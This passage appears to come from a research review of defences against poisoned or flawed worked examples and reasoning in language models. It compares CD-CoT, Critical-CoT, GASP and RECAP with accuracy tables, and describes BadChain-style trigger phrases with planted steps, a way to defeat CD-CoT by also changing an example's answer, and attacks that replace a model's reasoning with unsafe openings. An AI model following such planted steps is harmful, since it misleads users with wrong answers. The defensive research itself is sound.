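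The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, averaged over three amounts of false steps. The method in the last row also uses one example known to be correct.

| Method | Base 9 | Base 11 | Commands | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.1 | 8.1 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Self-correction | 14.8 | 5.5 | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| Rephrasing the prompt | 17.6 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 47.6 |
| Hiding and refilling parts | 16.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 56.3 |
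| Self-consistency | 18.5 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| CD-CoT | 53.7 | 28.3 | 42.2 | 50.1 |

Self-correction raised accuracy slightly on the base-9 task and lowered it on the other three. Hiding and refilling parts of the prompt gave the best result on family relations and the worst on commands. When the model refilled the text in one base-9 example, it kept the inserted step and added a new mistake, giving 8 as the remainder when 14 is divided by 9.

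With flawed examples, self-consistency helped on all four tasks, but by no more than 10 points. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not those that most attempts share. In base 9, self-consistency raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% when the examples were correct, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% when each contained six false steps.

A check for contradictions has a similar weakness. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) tested one on triggered examples like those in BadChain. After answering, the model looked for conflicts between its reasoning and its answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B still adopted the planted step in 63.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 86.7% without the check. The planted step led logically to the wrong answer, so the reasoning and the answer often didn't conflict.

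### One clean example as a reference

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CD-CoT (contrastive denoising with noisy chain of thought), needs a single example that someone has checked. It has four steps:

1. The model compares each suspect example with the clean one and rewrites the suspect reasoning to match it. It does this five times per example.
2. A program keeps the rewrites that still end in the example's original answer, and picks two of them at random.
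3. The program builds two prompts from these rewrites and adds the clean example to both. The model answers the query five times in total.
4. The most common answer wins.

In the study, the average improvement over ordinary prompts was 17.8 percentage points across five tasks, counting both irrelevant and false steps. For false steps alone, it was 19.8 points.

Most of the benefit came from the clean example and the rewriting. With false steps in base 9, voting alone reached 18.5% accuracy and the full method 53.7%. With correct examples, the two did about equally well. A clean example also helped more than pointing out where the error was. When Zhou and colleagues told the model the position of the first bad step, accuracy reached only 20.9% in base 9, and on family relations it fell from 32.8% to 12.8%.

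With three suspect examples, CD-CoT needs 15 rewrites and then five answers per query. The rewriting doesn't depend on the query, so a developer with a fixed prompt could do it once and reuse the result. The model must also be able to do the rewriting. With four false steps per base-9 example, CD-CoT raised Gemini Pro's accuracy from 21.2% to 76.7%, but left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2.7%.

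A more serious limitation is that the selection in step 2 depends on the answer in each example being correct. Suppose the suspect example gives 143 for 86 + 57 in base 9. The program discards a correct rewrite, which ends in 154, and keeps one that adds in decimal and ends in 143. NoRa contains no wrong answers, so the tests could not reveal this problem. An attacker who knew about the method could exploit it by changing the answer as well as the steps.

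### Training a model to inspect its examples

Truong and Le wrote an instruction that warns the model about planted steps and tells it to inspect the examples, name any suspicious step and the phrase that triggers it, and then solve the problem without them. Developers can use it without training the model, but it lengthens every request and leads the model to flag harmless text. In one ordinary word problem, the model flagged the words "For Christmas" as an attacker's trigger.

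The full method, Critical-CoT, therefore uses the instruction only to produce training data. A clean model answers poisoned prompts that include the instruction. Truong and Le then fine-tune the model they want to protect to give the same responses without the instruction. Half of the training prompts are clean, so the model also learns when not to flag a problem.

A second stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. For a poisoned prompt, the better response ignores the planted step and the worse one follows it. For a clean prompt, the better response solves the problem and the worse one raises a false alarm.

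On GSM8K, this training raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy under attack from 9.7% to 92.2%, while its accuracy without an attack fell from 93.9% to 91.7%. About 1,000 training prompts were enough, and the protected model needs no extra instruction when in use.

| Training | Named the planted step | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean prompts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.7 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
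| First stage only | 92.6 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 13.4 |
| Second stage only | 24.3 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 98.9 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 1.0 |

The second stage alone protected accuracy almost as well as the full method, even though the model named the planted step in only about a quarter of cases. Naming the planted step therefore seems to add little to accuracy, but it alerts the user to a problem with the examples.

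Truong and Le tested Critical-CoT only on examples with a trigger phrase and an extra step. It is unclear whether the method helps when a prompt has neither, such as one that consistently uses decimal addition for base-9 sums. It is also unclear how well the method handles new triggers, because Truong and Le describe their two main test triggers as unseen but also list them as examples of the triggers used in training.

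### Training on corrupted solutions to the query

Most other training methods put the error in the model's solution to the query instead of in an example. In guided adversarial self-play, or GASP, Li and colleagues have one model play two roles. As the polluter, it rewrites a short stretch of a correct solution to make it misleading but still natural to read. As the agent, it continues from the altered text. The agent earns a reward if its final answer is right, and the polluter earns one if that answer is wrong, so the corruptions get harder to overcome as the agent improves.

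At first the model hardly ever recovers, so there is almost nothing to reward. If it recovers 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Li and colleagues solve this by showing the model both the correct and the altered stretch and having it write a short repair. They then train the model to be more likely to write this repair when it sees only the altered stretch.

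One study tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K solutions that GPT-5 had corrupted. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 44.4% with self-play alone, 66.9% with repairs written by GPT-5, and 98.7% with its own repairs. Its own repairs probably work better because the model already assigns such text a fairly high probability, so training has less to change. Accuracy on uncorrupted problems also rose, from 84.9% to 93.7%.

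GASP also raised Qwen3-8B's success rate at finding and explaining the first wrong step from 18.2% to 95.1%. Such a model might be good at checking examples before they go into a prompt, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

Nam and colleagues used a simpler approach. During reinforcement learning, they added wrong answers to the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points (a relative gain of 43%) when the wrong answers appeared to be the model's own, and by about 20 points (60%) when they came from the user.

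The larger gain is partly due to the comparison with ordinary training, which cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 71.6% to 14.4% on science questions that included a user's wrong suggestion. The alternative training would look less effective next to the untrained model. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on logical reasoning but about 18 to 21 points on social reasoning. The alternative training also didn't reliably help models correct their mistakes over several attempts of their own.

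Failed solutions can serve as training material too. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) started with problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts. A model learns little from such problems through reinforcement learning, because the training signal depends on how much the rewards vary. For a success rate of p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at 95% and peaks at 0.5 when p is 50%.

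Kim and colleagues took one of the rare failed solutions to each problem and cut it off where the model's chance of recovering was closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems gave 40.7%. Cutting every failed solution at half its length worked almost as well and didn't require searching for the best place to cut.

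### Training on unsafe reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to safety in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. Their method, RECAP, starts the model's reasoning in the wrong direction and rewards the model for a good final response. The starting reasoning leans towards helping with harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones.

After reinforcement learning with flawed openings, a Llama model with eight billion parameters responded safely to 98.7% of harmful requests with an unsafe opening, compared with 79.2% after the same training without flawed openings. Its responses to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also became more helpful. Peng and colleagues settled on flawed openings for half of the prompts. When every safety prompt had one, the model did not learn to start safe reasoning by itself.

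Peng and colleagues also tested attacks designed to defeat the method. In one, the attacker replaces the model's entire reasoning, so that it has no chance to reconsider before it responds. With the method, the Llama model still gave safe responses in 98.1% of cases, compared with 70.3% with ordinary training. In another, the attacker repeatedly restarts the reasoning from the same unsafe opening. After three rounds, the figures were 97.4% and 69.7%.

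They leave mathematics for future work because many lines of reasoning can lead to a correct or an incorrect solution, and it is hard to know which flawed ones would teach a model most.

### Adversarial training of small transformers

Anwar and colleagues, who studied how one altered example can control a small transformer, also trained such models on prompts with examples deliberately altered to cause errors. This made the models considerably harder to control, whether the researchers trained them this way from the start or added the training later. It also protected the models against stronger attacks than those used in training.

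To resist such attacks, a model has to limit how much any one example counts. In the earlier case with the labels 2, 2, 2 and 34, the 34 raises the average to 10 but leaves the median at 2. A linear transformer with one layer can't learn such a limit, because it always adds up its examples. Deeper models with ordinary attention can compute something closer to a median, though what method they learn is unclear. These models only do linear regression, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training would protect a language model from a false worked example.

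### Which errors and attackers the tests covered

| Protection | Tested on flawed demonstrations? | Tested against an attacker who adapts to it? |
|---|---|---|
| CD-CoT | Yes, but only with correct answers | No |
| Critical-CoT | Yes, but only with a trigger | No |
| GASP | No, on corrupted solutions to the query and reworded questions | The polluter adapts in training, but GPT-5 wrote the test corruptions |
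| Reinforcement learning with synthetic errors | No, on wrong answers to the query | No |
| Training on failed solutions | No, on the model's own failed solutions | No |
| RECAP | No, on misleading safety reasoning about the query | Yes |
| Adversarial training of small transformers | Yes, on numerical examples | Yes |

A model that learns to handle errors in partial solutions might still be misled by errors in demonstrations, which are about a different question. Training could protect against both if it teaches models to check any text they are given, but none of these studies tested that directly.

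### Following examples and doubting them

A model that distrusts its examples may also ignore a correct rule that it hasn't seen before. Kim and colleagues measured a version of this problem with partial solutions. They gave models the first 30% of either a wrong or a correct solution to each of 131 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

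| Opening supplied | Original model | Model trained on failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| From a wrong solution | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| From a correct solution | 70.3 | 65.5 |

Training gained 8.6 points when the opening was wrong and lost 4.8 when it was correct. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but its importance depends on how often the opening is wrong. The gains and losses balance when about 36% of openings are wrong. If 2% of the examples in a collection were wrong, a similar model would lose more from doubting the correct ones than it would gain from resisting the wrong ones. The break-even percentage would be different for demonstrations, but the same calculation applies.

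The conflict is greater for rules that apply only under certain conditions. Suppose a shop's worked examples add 20% to the price whenever an order contains the word "express". These examples have the same structure as the BadChain examples that contain a trigger. A model that has learned to drop such steps might charge 50 dollars for an express order that should cost 60.

Truong and Le argue that false alarms do little harm because the phrases the model ignores don't affect the answer. This is true of the school problems in their clean tests, but not of the shop. We can therefore infer little from their low false-alarm rate about how the protected model would treat a legitimate conditional rule. Disabling the attention heads that pass on false examples may have a similar drawback.

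CD-CoT does better in this respect. With correct base-9 examples, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46.4% to 60.7%, so it didn't make the model abandon the unfamiliar rule. But CD-CoT had a clean example that showed which rule to use.

Consistency across examples can help a model distinguish a slip from a rule, but it can't show whether the user wants the rule or a saboteur planted it. To determine that, the model needs evidence from outside the examples, such as an instruction, a trusted source or a calculation.

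Stating the rule in words is an easy protection, because the model can then check the examples against it. Training could also reward both learning from correct examples and rejecting false ones. RECAP takes a similar approach, using flawed reasoning that leans towards helping as well as flawed reasoning that leans towards refusing. For worked examples, training could mix false demonstrations of familiar rules with correct demonstrations of unfamiliar ones, so that a model couldn't earn every reward by always copying the examples or always ignoring them.

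When the evidence is unclear, a model can point out the conflict instead of silently choosing a side. A user who wants the unusual rule can then confirm it. An agent that works alone has nobody to ask, so it depends more on checks made before the example entered its memory.
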